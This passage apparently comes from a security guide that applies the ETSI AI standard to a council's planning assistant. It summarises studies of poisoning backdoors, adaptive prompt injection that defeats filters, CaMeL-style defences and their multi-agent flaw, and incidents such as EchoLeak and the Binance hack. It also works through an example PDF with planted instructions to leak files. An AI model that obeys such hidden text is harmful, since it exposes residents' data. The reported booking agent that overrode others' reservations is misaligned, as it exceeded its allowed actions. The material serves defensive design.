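Provision 5.2.1-4.1, from the development phase, requires organisations to check and sanitise data and inputs, and to do so again when they revise a model in response to feedback. This works well for unexpected inputs. Ordinary code can reject a PDF that is password-protected or 4,000 pages long and prompt the applicant to rescan a blank page, and a tester can try each of these cases.

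Poisoned training data is much harder to catch. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of it an attacker needs. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

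The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Developers therefore can't rely on a large volume of clean data to protect a model, and a cleaning process that leaves 0.1 per cent of bad data may leave far more than an attacker needs.

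The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, so routine testing could easily miss the problem. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. Further training on clean text weakened it only slowly. When they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

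The largest model in the experiments is small by current standards, and gibberish does less harm than a stolen file. The experiments don't show whether 250 documents could teach a leading model a subtler behaviour, such as favouring one property company's applications.

Provision 5.2.4-2 requires Developers to document where public training data came from, because they are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The next provision recommends recording each page's address and the date of collection. These records help a Developer to trace a reported attack but don't prevent one. The council can't check its rented model's training data at all. If it ever fine-tunes a model on old case files, it should remember that a single busy planning agent may have written several hundred of them.

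This layer's other job is to catch hidden instructions in uploads. Vendors sell filters for this, usually small models that classify text as safe or hostile. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including four such filters. Researchers had mostly tested these defences against fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used software that revised each attack based on its result, and ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

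The software got past three of the filters more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent of the time. Many of the texts that got through looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate documents.

These rates probably overstate the danger to the council, because the software received each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, information an applicant can't get. But the human contestants, who had only limited feedback, also produced hundreds of successful attacks on the filters.

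VentureBeat reports that a filter and an auditing model from Meta together cut successful attacks from 17.6 to 1.75 per cent on AgentDojo, a public set of office, banking and travel tasks for AI agents. A vendor can quote an impressive figure like this, but the attacks in the test were fixed in advance, and a determined attacker would adapt. Nasr and colleagues call filters limited, but useful because they stop unsophisticated attackers. Most applicants who would paste a trick from a forum into a PDF are unsophisticated, so a filter has some value to the council as long as nothing important depends on it.

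### Training the model to resist

Model providers train their models to ignore instructions in documents. The council can't change this training, so its only decision here is which model to rent.

Training on a fixed collection of attacks gives poor protection. One defence of this kind had a reported attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo, which Nasr and colleagues raised to 96 per cent. They note that in image recognition, too, training gave meaningful robustness only when it generated new attacks against the model as it learned. Even then, the model resisted only the kinds of attack used in training.

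Recent commercial models do better in their developers' own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI figures from August 2026 in which direct prompt injection succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time. Instructions hidden in e-mails, files and other content succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time on average, or about 75 times as often. The planning assistant is mainly exposed to these hidden instructions.

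The attack success rate also depends heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes with a model). In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 per cent without extra safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

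If those 200 attempts had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded in every case. The lower figure suggests that attacks fail in some cases however often they are repeated. The earlier estimate that ten tries would give an attacker a 65 per cent chance against the council's filter assumed that the tries were independent, so it may be somewhat too high.

Outside tests also show low but nonzero failure rates. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. Models have improved since, and Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark.

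Attackers' tools are improving as well. In a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, human contestants broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. When OpenAI later tested GPT-5.1, the company's automated attacker succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and people in 13 per cent. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the council should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks require skilled attackers.

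### What security costs in performance

According to the title of Principle 2, a system should have "security as well as functionality and performance". Sometimes an organisation can have all three, because some security measures, such as rejecting 4,000-page PDFs, inconvenience almost nobody. Other measures make the system work less well.

Researchers describe this trade-off for classifiers with two figures. Ordinary accuracy is the share of normal inputs that the model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker can alter each input, within stated limits, in whatever way is most likely to fool it. Robust accuracy is meaningful only with those limits, because an attacker who can replace the whole site plan can always fool the model.

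Suppose the council can choose between two models for reading site plans (the figures are invented). It receives 4,000 applications a year, each with one plan, and applicants have retouched 40 of the plans.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 96% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 40% | 75% |
| Errors on 3,960 honest plans | 158 | 396 |
| Errors on 40 retouched plans | 24 | 10 |

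Model B lets through 14 fewer retouched plans but misreads 238 more unaltered ones. It is the better choice only if missing a retouched plan costs the council more than 17 times as much as misreading an unaltered one. If a misreading costs £50 in staff time, the break-even point is about £850, and a boundary dispute could easily cost more. But if a caseworker compares every boundary with the official map anyway, she will catch most errors of both kinds, and the council should choose Model A.

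For systems that act through tools, the equivalent figures are the share of attacks that succeed and the share of ordinary tasks the system completes. *The Same Zero* (2026) measured both on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 576 attacks against each defence.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Warnings in the model's instructions | 1.9% | 87.7% |
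| A gate that checks each action before it happens | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| A strict filter on which tools the model may use | 0.0% | 25.0% |

The gate prevents almost nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed and lowers task completion by 6.9 percentage points. Using the tool filter to reduce the attack success rate from 0.5 per cent to zero lowers task completion by another 54.7 points. An assistant that finishes a quarter of its work is of little use, and staff may go back to pasting documents into an unapproved chatbot, which is worse for security.

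The warnings appear to have no drawbacks, but the attacks used to test them came from a fixed set. Nasr and colleagues tested two similar defences, one that marks out the untrusted text and one that repeats the user's request after it. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

### Separating instructions from untrusted text

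Filters, warnings and training are weak for the same reason, which David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

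A language model doesn't keep instructions separate from documents, because both reach it in one stream of text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that an outsider can always trick into misusing its powers. Designers should therefore make attacks less likely and less damaging, mainly with safeguards that don't rely on a language model. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of the technology.

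The test results fit his argument well, since none of the 12 defences withstood adaptive attackers. But the argument is about how current models work and would not apply to a new kind of model. It also concerns only the model itself, so a designer can still build a system that limits the harm when the model is confused.

The best-known attempt is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Suppose a caseworker asks the planning assistant to summarise a drainage report and e-mail the summary to the applicant:

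1. A planning model sees the caseworker's request and a list of tools, but not the report. It writes a short program: fetch the report, have it summarised, look up the applicant's address, send the e-mail.
2. A separate reading model, which has no tools, reads the report and returns a summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before the e-mail goes out, the interpreter checks it against the council's rules, such as one that allows data from a case to go only to that case's applicant.

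If the report contains a hidden instruction to send out another applicant's file, the reading model may well try to follow it. But the model cannot send anything, and the program has no step that fetches another file, so the protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

CaMeL would defend the council strongly against theft of the file but only weakly against wrongful acceptance, because it doesn't guarantee that the summary is true. The hidden text can still make the reading model report that a deficient drainage plan meets the rules. If the program accepts complete applications and returns incomplete ones, the text can also influence whether it accepts or returns this one.

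Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that several AI agents share. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that set even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not make it immune, since stronger attacks exist.

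Papers that present rival designs report larger losses:

- In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival.
- In one set of results in *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL let through 0.4 per cent of attacks and completed about 40 per cent of ordinary tasks. The rival let through 1.3 per cent and completed about 85 per cent.
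- In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks once the researchers switched on its rules about where data may go, roughly half as many as the rival.

The rivals' designers have a reason to show CaMeL at its worst, and one of Peters-Gill's co-authors helped create CaMeL, so neither side is neutral. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without its data rules, which probably explains part of the gap. A council that wants the check in step 4 should expect losses closer to the rivals' figures unless it writes data rules to suit its own work.

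CaMeL also uses more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested it on 17 tasks in a graphical interface, and the models produced about 35 times as much text as they did without a defence. Part of the increase may come from giving the defended system up to five attempts per task. Plans for a graphical interface also have to cover many possible screens, so document work should use less computing.

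The guarantee fails when one AI agent gives instructions to another. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, each of three agents ran CaMeL. The first fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a hidden instruction. The second had the details summarised and passed the summary to the third, which sent messages. The third treated everything it received as a trusted request, so it obeyed the instruction and e-mailed the details to an outsider.

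Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attack in their tests succeeded after the fix, but it reduced the task completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average. The council should check for the same flaw if its supplier connects the planning assistant to another AI product, because connecting two secure products may make them insecure.

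### Checks on what comes out

Output checks are the last chance to stop a bad action. They work best as ordinary code with a definite rule, because a hidden instruction can't make such code allow an exception. Examples are the threat model's limit on who can receive e-mails and its check for required documents.

Such rules fail when the programmer forgets a case. All three attacks that got past the gate in *The Same Zero* changed a password, an action the gate didn't stop. The gate also looked for a single "recipient" field, but AgentDojo's e-mail tool has separate fields for recipients, copies and blind copies, so the council's tester should try to leak the dummy file through each of them.

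A rule about form doesn't check content, so an e-mail that goes to the right applicant but makes a false statement about drainage passes every check above. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a similar limit of sandboxes, which confine a program to a closed-off part of a computer. If the sandbox permits e-mail, a plausible message can still leak sensitive data.

The council could use a second language model to review the first one's output. This may catch ordinary mistakes, but Nasr and colleagues found that adversarial text can get past such reviewers too. A stranger's text reaches both models, so the council shouldn't count them as two independent defences.

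### Failing safely and recovering

The ETSI standard has several provisions on recovery, all in the development phase. System Operators have to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI systems (5.2.1-3) and should be able to restore a "known good state" (5.2.1-3.1). Developers and System Operators also have to create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans (5.2.2-5). The designer has to make these plans possible, since operators can restore an old version of the policy library only if the system kept one.

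The main design choice is what the system does by default when a part fails. A system that "fails open" carries on without the failed part, and one that "fails closed" stops. The planning assistant should fail closed for anything that sends data out or accepts an application, but applicants should always be able to submit one.

| What goes wrong | What the planning assistant should do |
|---|---|
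| The model is unavailable | Keep the upload page open, put applications in the caseworkers' queue and tell applicants that a person will reply. Make no recommendations |
| The model is unsure, or two readings of a document disagree | Send the application to a caseworker with the doubtful passage marked. Don't guess |
| The program that extracts text from PDFs fails | Hold the file for a caseworker. Don't give the model the raw file instead |
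| An output check fails or doesn't respond | Hold the e-mail. Don't send it unchecked |
| Somebody finds a hostile instruction or a false policy document | Switch off e-mail, restore the last good version and list every case that the text could have affected |

"Unsure" needs a definition that an attacker can't control. If the assistant reports its own confidence, an attacker can use hidden text to tell it to report 99 per cent. Signals from outside the model are safer, such as an empty required field, or text that the extraction program finds but that doesn't appear in an image of the page.

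The council can let the assistant fail closed because it receives only about 16 applications per working day. A three-day outage would leave about 48 for caseworkers to check by hand, which would take 16 hours at 20 minutes each. This works as long as staff remember how to do the checks, so the council should switch the assistant off for a day every few months to let them practise. A service that made thousands of decisions an hour couldn't rely on manual checks and might need a simpler backup model.

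Failing closed also means that an attacker could delay a rival's application by flooding the council with documents that the assistant can only assess with low confidence. The upload limits in the threat model reduce this risk, and caseworkers should take referrals in order of deadline so that a flood doesn't delay urgent cases.

Logs help the council notice an attack before it succeeds. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls may be an early sign. If the assistant tries and fails three times in a morning to open a record outside the current case, somebody should look at the document it was reading.

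### Which layers the council should fund first

The council should start with the layers that still work after the model has been fooled:

1. **Output rules in ordinary code**, together with the access restriction that the council has already chosen. They deal with the most harmful attack, and a tester can check them completely.
2. **The manual fallback and saved versions.** These cost little, and the council needs them for ordinary outages too.
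3. **A separate reading model without tools.** This takes more development work but limits attacks that nobody has thought of yet.
4. **A commercial filter**, if money remains. The earlier calculation showed that it doesn't pay for itself at two attempts a year once access is restricted.

The third item can be simpler than CaMeL, which has a model write a new program for every request because requests vary. The council checks 4,000 applications a year using the same steps, so its developers can write that program once. The reading model would fill in a form with fixed fields, such as the site's area and whether the plan shows a boundary, and ordinary code would do the rest. Hidden text could still make the model fill in a field incorrectly, but it couldn't add a step to the program. This design should avoid much of the drop in completed tasks that CaMeL causes, although nobody has measured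 this for a system like the council's.

Free-form questions from caseworkers and applicants don't follow fixed steps. The assistant can answer them without being able to send or change anything, and a caseworker can send any e-mail herself.

### Whether "shall withstand" is achievable

Read strictly, provision 5.1.2-2 requires every attack to fail. Nobody can currently show this for a system that lets a language model act on text from strangers, so nobody could honestly claim conformity for the planning assistant. The strict reading also conflicts with ETSI's warning that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite controls. Under the loosest reading, an organisation could install any filter and declare that its system withstands attack, which would make the requirement meaningless.

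Defence in depth is the more sensible reading. Under it, a system withstands an attack if the damage stays within limits the organisation set in advance and normal service returns within a set time. The ETSI guide supports this reading. Because organisations don't always prevent breaches, its entry for the provision recommends planning for compromise by including monitoring, incident response and recovery in the design.

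The provision's wording also supports this reading. "Withstand" applies to "AI system failure" as well as to attacks. When applied to failure, the word can only mean limiting the consequences and recovering, because the failure has already happened. It would be odd if the same verb meant stopping every attack.

ETSI could have stated more clearly what withstanding attack and failure requires. A draft European standard for high-risk AI systems, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282), covers measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, where appropriate to the risks. This wording is close to that of the EU AI Act's article on robustness and gives an assessor separate things to look for.

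In defence in depth, extra layers add protection only if they fail for different reasons. An organisation could count three filters as three layers, but Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters as well as single ones. At least one layer should keep working when the model obeys the attacker, and the organisation should test that layer on the assumption that the model will.

Since the standard sets no threshold, the council should write its own. For the planning assistant, it might read: "No single upload can expose records from more than one case. No application is accepted without its compulsory documents, whatever the model recommends. If the model fails, people can still apply, and caseworkers start on the queue within one working day."

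Each sentence has a test, in line with the guide's recommendation to link every control to specific test cases. A tester can replace the model with a script that always does what an attacker would want. If the limits still hold, the council has good evidence that the system withstands the attacks those limits cover. The council needs a separate defence against wrong answers that look right, and relies mainly on the caseworker for this.

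## Limiting what the system can do and vetting outside components

A hidden instruction can only make the planning assistant do what it has permission to do, so removing permissions is often the easiest defence. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, Provision 5.1.2-6 of the ETSI standard requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that its permissions are "only provided as required for functionality" and that someone has assessed their risk. Security engineers call giving a system only the permissions it needs "least privilege".

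An assistant that doesn't need to change case records shouldn't be able to, however small the risk. If it needs to send e-mail, it can be given permission only after a risk assessment. The weak point in this rule is the word "functionality", because the organisation defines it. A council could justify almost any permission if its design document describes the assistant's function as "helps with planning applications", but "finds missing documents in one application and drafts a request for them" would rule out most.

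The council also needs a system other than the assistant to enforce the permission. If "Open only the current case" is just a line in the assistant's instructions, text in a PDF can override it. The council should give the assistant its own account and have the records system refuse any request outside the open case. If the assistant used a caseworker's account, it could reach everything the caseworker can.

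### Listing every integration and the harm it could do

For a chatbot, the ETSI guide suggests listing all the proposed integrations with their permissions and asking a security specialist what harm an attacker who had taken over the chatbot could do with them. The guide also recommends considering what would happen if the chatbot used the integrations in the wrong order or for unintended purposes.

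The assessment should cover "all possible model states, not just the designed or expected ones". Because nobody can list every possible state of a language model, a workable substitute is to assume that the model does whatever the attacker wants and check what its permissions still prevent.

The table shows the supplier's original design for the planning assistant and the design the council adopts after the exercise.

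| Integration | Broad version | What the specialist could do with it | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case records | Reads every case | Collect objectors' addresses and medical details | Reads only the open case |
| E-mail | Sends any text and any file to anyone | Send files out, or defraud applicants from a genuine council address | Fills in one of six fixed templates, addressed to the applicant on record, with no attachments |
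| Case system | Changes and deletes entries | Mark an incomplete application as complete, or delete an objection | Saves drafts for a caseworker |
| Policy library | Reads and edits | Plant a false rule that affects every later case | Reads only |
| Web | Opens any page | Smuggle data out inside the address of a page | No access; staff copy in policy documents |
| Image input | On, because the model supports it | Hide instructions in a photograph | Off until the council needs it |

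The e-mail rule is stricter than the one in the threat model, which allowed files from the open case. It works only if the templates have no free text, because a box for "further comments" could leak a whole case file. "Please send us [document] by [date]" is safe if the assistant picks the document from a list of 14 and ordinary code calculates the date. Six templates and 14 documents allow at most 84 different messages, which is too few to convey a phone number.

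The restriction makes the assistant less useful because caseworkers have to write unusual e-mails themselves. If 300 applications a year need one and each e-mail takes ten minutes, that is 50 hours of work a year.

### One hostile PDF in both versions

Suppose an applicant uploads an 80-page drainage report. Small print on page 60 contains instructions for any AI system reading it to open a neighbour's case, e-mail the documents to an outside address and mark the application as complete. The print is visible, so the program that strips invisible text leaves it in. A caseworker then asks the assistant to check the report.

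In the broad version, the assistant reads page 60 and follows the instructions there. The records system opens the neighbour's case because the assistant's account can access every case. The e-mail service accepts the outside address, and the case system records the application as complete. All three systems work as configured, so none raises an alarm.

In the restricted version, the small print misleads the model just as easily. But the records system blocks access to the neighbour's case and logs the attempt, and the e-mail tool has no field for an address. The most the assistant can do is save a draft recommending acceptance. Ordinary code rejects the draft if a compulsory document is missing. If all the documents are present but the drainage plan is poor, the false recommendation reaches the caseworker.

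Data can still leak through the chat window. The open case includes objectors' letters, so the small print could make the assistant quote an objector's phone number when the applicant next asks a question. This is part of the residual risk the head of planning accepted. The council could reduce it by running applicants' chats from a separate account that can't read objectors' letters.

### Functions nobody uses

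Provision 5.1.3-1.2 requires Developers to manage the risks of models with functions the system doesn't need, when those extra functions increase risk. ETSI's example is a model that accepts several kinds of input in a system that uses only one. Switching off the extra functions is usually the simplest way to comply, though the provision doesn't require it.

For a text-only chatbot, the ETSI guide suggests disabling or restricting features such as speech, either with guardrails or by blocking them at the API. Blocking is better because a guardrail that relies on the model to ignore images can fail, while a few lines of code that forward only text keep images from reaching the model at all. The council's tester can check this by sending an image. The same approach applies to web search, running code and remembering earlier conversations, if the rented model offers them.

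Providers can help by separating functions. The guide recommends that a platform offer a text-only API alongside the more capable one, and a choice of preset voices instead of voice cloning.

AI-driven attack tools strengthen the case for removing functions. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, but that software agents can now examine everybody's old APIs and forgotten websites. He wants organizations to keep only the features, dependencies and vendor integrations they can justify. His argument is about whole networks, but it also applies to an image function that the council never uses and therefore never tests.

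An organisation should check that a function is unused before removing it. The guide suggests that a fraud detector analysing only transaction data does not need location-based predictions. A bank that uses the place of payment to spot stolen cards would lose accuracy by following that advice.

### Why agents strain the provision

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out its own actions, usually through connections to other systems. The ETSI guide's entry on 5.1.2-6 warns that such actions "are not fully predictable" and that an attacker can coerce the system into taking them.

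Least privilege depends on someone being able to list the necessary permissions in advance. The council can do this for checking whether an application is complete, because the steps are always the same, but not for a task like "sort out this applicant's complaint", which might require the case file, last year's letters or the fee records. If the council gives the agent access to all of them, it largely gives up least privilege. If it gives access to very few, the agent will often fail, as happened with the strict tool filter on AgentDojo.

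Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An assistant that needs to read the open case and can also open web pages can leak an objector's phone number by putting it in the address of a page on an attacker's server. With five tools, a specialist has ten pairs to consider. With 20 tools, there are 190 pairs and 6,840 ways to use three different tools in sequence.

A quicker check is whether the agent combines access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft, but the agent could still delete records or make false recommendations.

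Agents can misuse a permission even when no attacker is involved. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that a user in Australia had asked to book gym classes. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it couldn't undo the removal. A simple list of permissions could easily have included changing bookings, since a booking assistant needs to do that, but it was a mistake to let the assistant change other people's bookings.

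For open-ended tasks, the council could have a small program outside the agent grant access to one case for one hour. The agent could request more, and a person could approve the riskier requests. This is somewhat slower, but it avoids giving the agent a permanent account that can reach everything.

### Two incidents

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's e-mail and documents. An attacker could send the user an e-mail containing instructions for Copilot. When the user later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the e-mail along with internal files, follow the instructions and put confidential text into the web address of an image. The user's browser would then send that text to the attacker when it fetched the image, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected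 no customers.

Provision 5.1.2-6 applies here, but its necessity requirement wouldn't have helped much, because Copilot has to read e-mail and files to do its job. The danger came from combining that access with automatic image loading, which few people would think to list as a permission. Only a risk assessment that considered the integrations together could have found that danger.

Attackers used mostly conventional methods to steal about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), a fake recruiter got an engineer to download malicious code. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' machines. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI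 tool* (2026) reports that on one of those machines they found permission to deploy containers, which are packages that hold a program and whatever it needs to run. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy a container and start the theft.

It is unclear how the AI tool gave the attackers control. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* describes a flaw in the tool, but the Binance statement it quotes refers only to "compromised internal AI tooling". Either way, 5.1.2-6 required somebody to ask why an AI tool reachable from one engineer's laptop could affect other people's laptops. The provision doesn't cover the container permission, because that belonged to an engineer, not an AI system. UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack* reports that the security executive Ori Segal lists overly broad deployment permissions among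 the parts of the attack that needed no language model. An organisation that restricted only its AI tools would have left those permissions in place.

Binance has since changed its internal AI tools and access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

### What the 2026 guidance on agents adds

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks of agents into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Two American agencies and one each from Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-authored it (CISA, 2026).

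*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is stricter than the ETSI standard. It recommends never giving an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. ETSI's Provision 5.1.2-6 would allow an agent to handle medical details if the function required it and somebody had assessed the risk. Under the agencies' advice, the council shouldn't give objectors' letters to an open-ended agent. The restricted assistant fits the advice better because its steps are fixed, but it still handles sensitive data. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends considering alternatives to agents, including dropping low-value processes.

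Britain's NCSC repeated the main points in August. Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the agency called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls.

In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents, as Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported. It then asked for views on securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that respondents regarded indirect prompt injection as the main threat. Several respondents, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, wanted at least one enforcement layer that follows definite rules and sits outside the model. Many also wanted each agent to have its own identity, with limited permissions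 that an organisation can revoke at machine speed.

In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating highly capable agents. The practices are mainly for AI developers but may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. An executive of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the recommended monitoring leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point matters to the council because the council enforces 5.1.2-6 through the assistant's account.

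In *EN 304 223*, a talk at ETSI's security conference in October, Cadzow (2026) described ETSI's standard as "setting the baseline for addressing agentic AI". That is reasonable as a minimum, because provision 5.1.2-6 applies to any AI system connected to others. But none of the provisions mentions agents, temporary permissions or instructions that one agent passes to another. An organisation that uses agents should follow the newer guidance on these points.

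This guidance is expert advice, and agreement among agencies doesn't measure how many attacks it would prevent.

### Vetting components

Permissions limit the damage a bad component can do, but the council should also try to avoid installing one. ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, divides AI supply chains into computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. Each can involve different suppliers with different standards of security.

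Three provisions of the ETSI standard deal with outsiders:

- **Components (5.1.2-4):** Developers and System Operators must assess the AI-specific risks of any external component, as part of their existing software process.
- **Providers (5.1.2-7):** They must carry out due diligence on an external provider and should ensure that it follows the standard.
- **Responsibility for risks (5.1.3-3):** Where an outside party is responsible for a risk in the organisation's infrastructure, the System Operator should obtain assurance that the party can deal with it.

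The ETSI guide recommends recording each component's source, version, licence and history, and using only approved sources. The Binance attack shows why. It began in June, when an engineer installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software, to get an AI coding assistant. The fake copy appeared in a search advertisement, according to a person quoted by The Straits Times. An internal store of approved software would have given the engineer a safer source.

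| Component of the planning assistant | Provenance | Integrity | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented language model | Named provider and version, under contract | The council has no file to check, so it fixes the version | Run the threat model's tests |
| Downloaded model that finds relevant passages in the policy library | Publisher's own site, with licence and model card | Compare the file's hash | Scan the file for code; check the results of 50 known searches |
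| Library that extracts text from PDFs | Approved software store | Compare the file's hash | Scan for known vulnerabilities; try damaged files |
| Policy documents | Issuing authority's site | Compare with the previous copy | A second person reads the changes |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires Developers to publish hashes for the model components they make available to others. The council should get the hash from somewhere other than the download page if it can, because an attacker who replaces the file may also replace the hash beside it.

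A matching hash shows that the council has the file the publisher released, but not that the file is safe. Scanning checks for code hidden in the saved file, as in the serialisation attacks in the bank's threat model. The council can largely avoid this problem by choosing a format that stores only the model's numbers.

Neither check finds a backdoor trained into the model, because the backdoor is in the weights. Provision 5.2.3-3 requires Developers and System Operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. Re-running them may reveal poor performance, but routine tests easily miss backdoors. This is another reason to give the model few permissions.

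### What to ask a supplier, and what to do if it refuses

The ETSI guide's advice on providers is brief: ask for evidence that they follow the standard. The council could make this more specific by requesting:

- a list of the "shall" provisions that apply to the supplier, with proof for each
- the latest independent security test, with its date and the version tested
- a statement of where uploads and prompts go, how long the supplier keeps them and whether anyone trains on them
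- the names of subcontractors that can see the data
- the time within which the supplier will report an incident or a change of model

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers 18 areas of control and could supply further questions. The council should check what each certificate covers, since one for the supplier's data centre may not cover the model.

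A small council has little influence over a large model provider, which may answer its questions with a link to a website or not at all. The ETSI guide allows a small organisation to review the provider's public documentation instead and record its findings. It also suggests asking for a simple self-assessment. If the council still can't get answers, it should compare other suppliers.

The council may find no better alternative. Provision 5.1.2-7 only recommends making sure that the provider follows the standard, so the council can use a provider that won't confirm this and still conform. But under 5.2.3-2, a System Operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model has to justify the decision in writing, for instance by explaining that no other supplier exists. It also has to assess the risk, apply controls and share the documentation with End-users. The council would therefore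 have to tell applicants that it had chosen a model it knew too little about, which may persuade managers to look harder for another.

Whether the council should reject a supplier depends on what the supplier won't disclose. If it won't disclose how often prompt injection succeeds, the council can assume the worst and rely on the restricted design. If it won't disclose whether it trains on uploads, the council shouldn't send it objectors' medical details, because no permission setting can protect them once they have left the council.

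### Keeping an audit trail

When something goes wrong, investigators need to know which model, data and instructions the assistant was using. Provision 5.1.2-3 requires Developers to document the system and create an audit trail covering the operation and life cycle of its models, datasets and prompts. Provision 5.2.4-3 only recommends a log of changes to system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The council should treat that log as compulsory, because 5.1.2-3 already requires an audit trail for prompts built into the system.

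For a chatbot, the ETSI guide recommends keeping prompts under version control, so that every change has a date and an explanation. If the chatbot looks things up, the log should also record its search terms and the documents retrieved, and the organisation should keep dated snapshots of smaller reference collections. Without a snapshot, the council couldn't tell whether a bad recommendation in March came from a false rule that somebody removed in April.

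A log line such as "14:32, assistant, access denied" tells an investigator very little. A useful entry for the hostile drainage report might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and event | 2 March, 14:32:07; event 88214 | Match it with other systems' logs |
| Request | Caseworker 12 asked for a check of the drainage report in case 3107 | Show that nobody asked for another case |
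| Model and settings | Version 4.1.2; image input off | Repeat the event on a test copy |
| System prompt | Version 37 | See whether a recent change made the attack easier |
| Text supplied to the model | Upload D-5521, pages 55 to 65, with the file's hash; policy snapshot of 27 February | Find the small print on page 60 |
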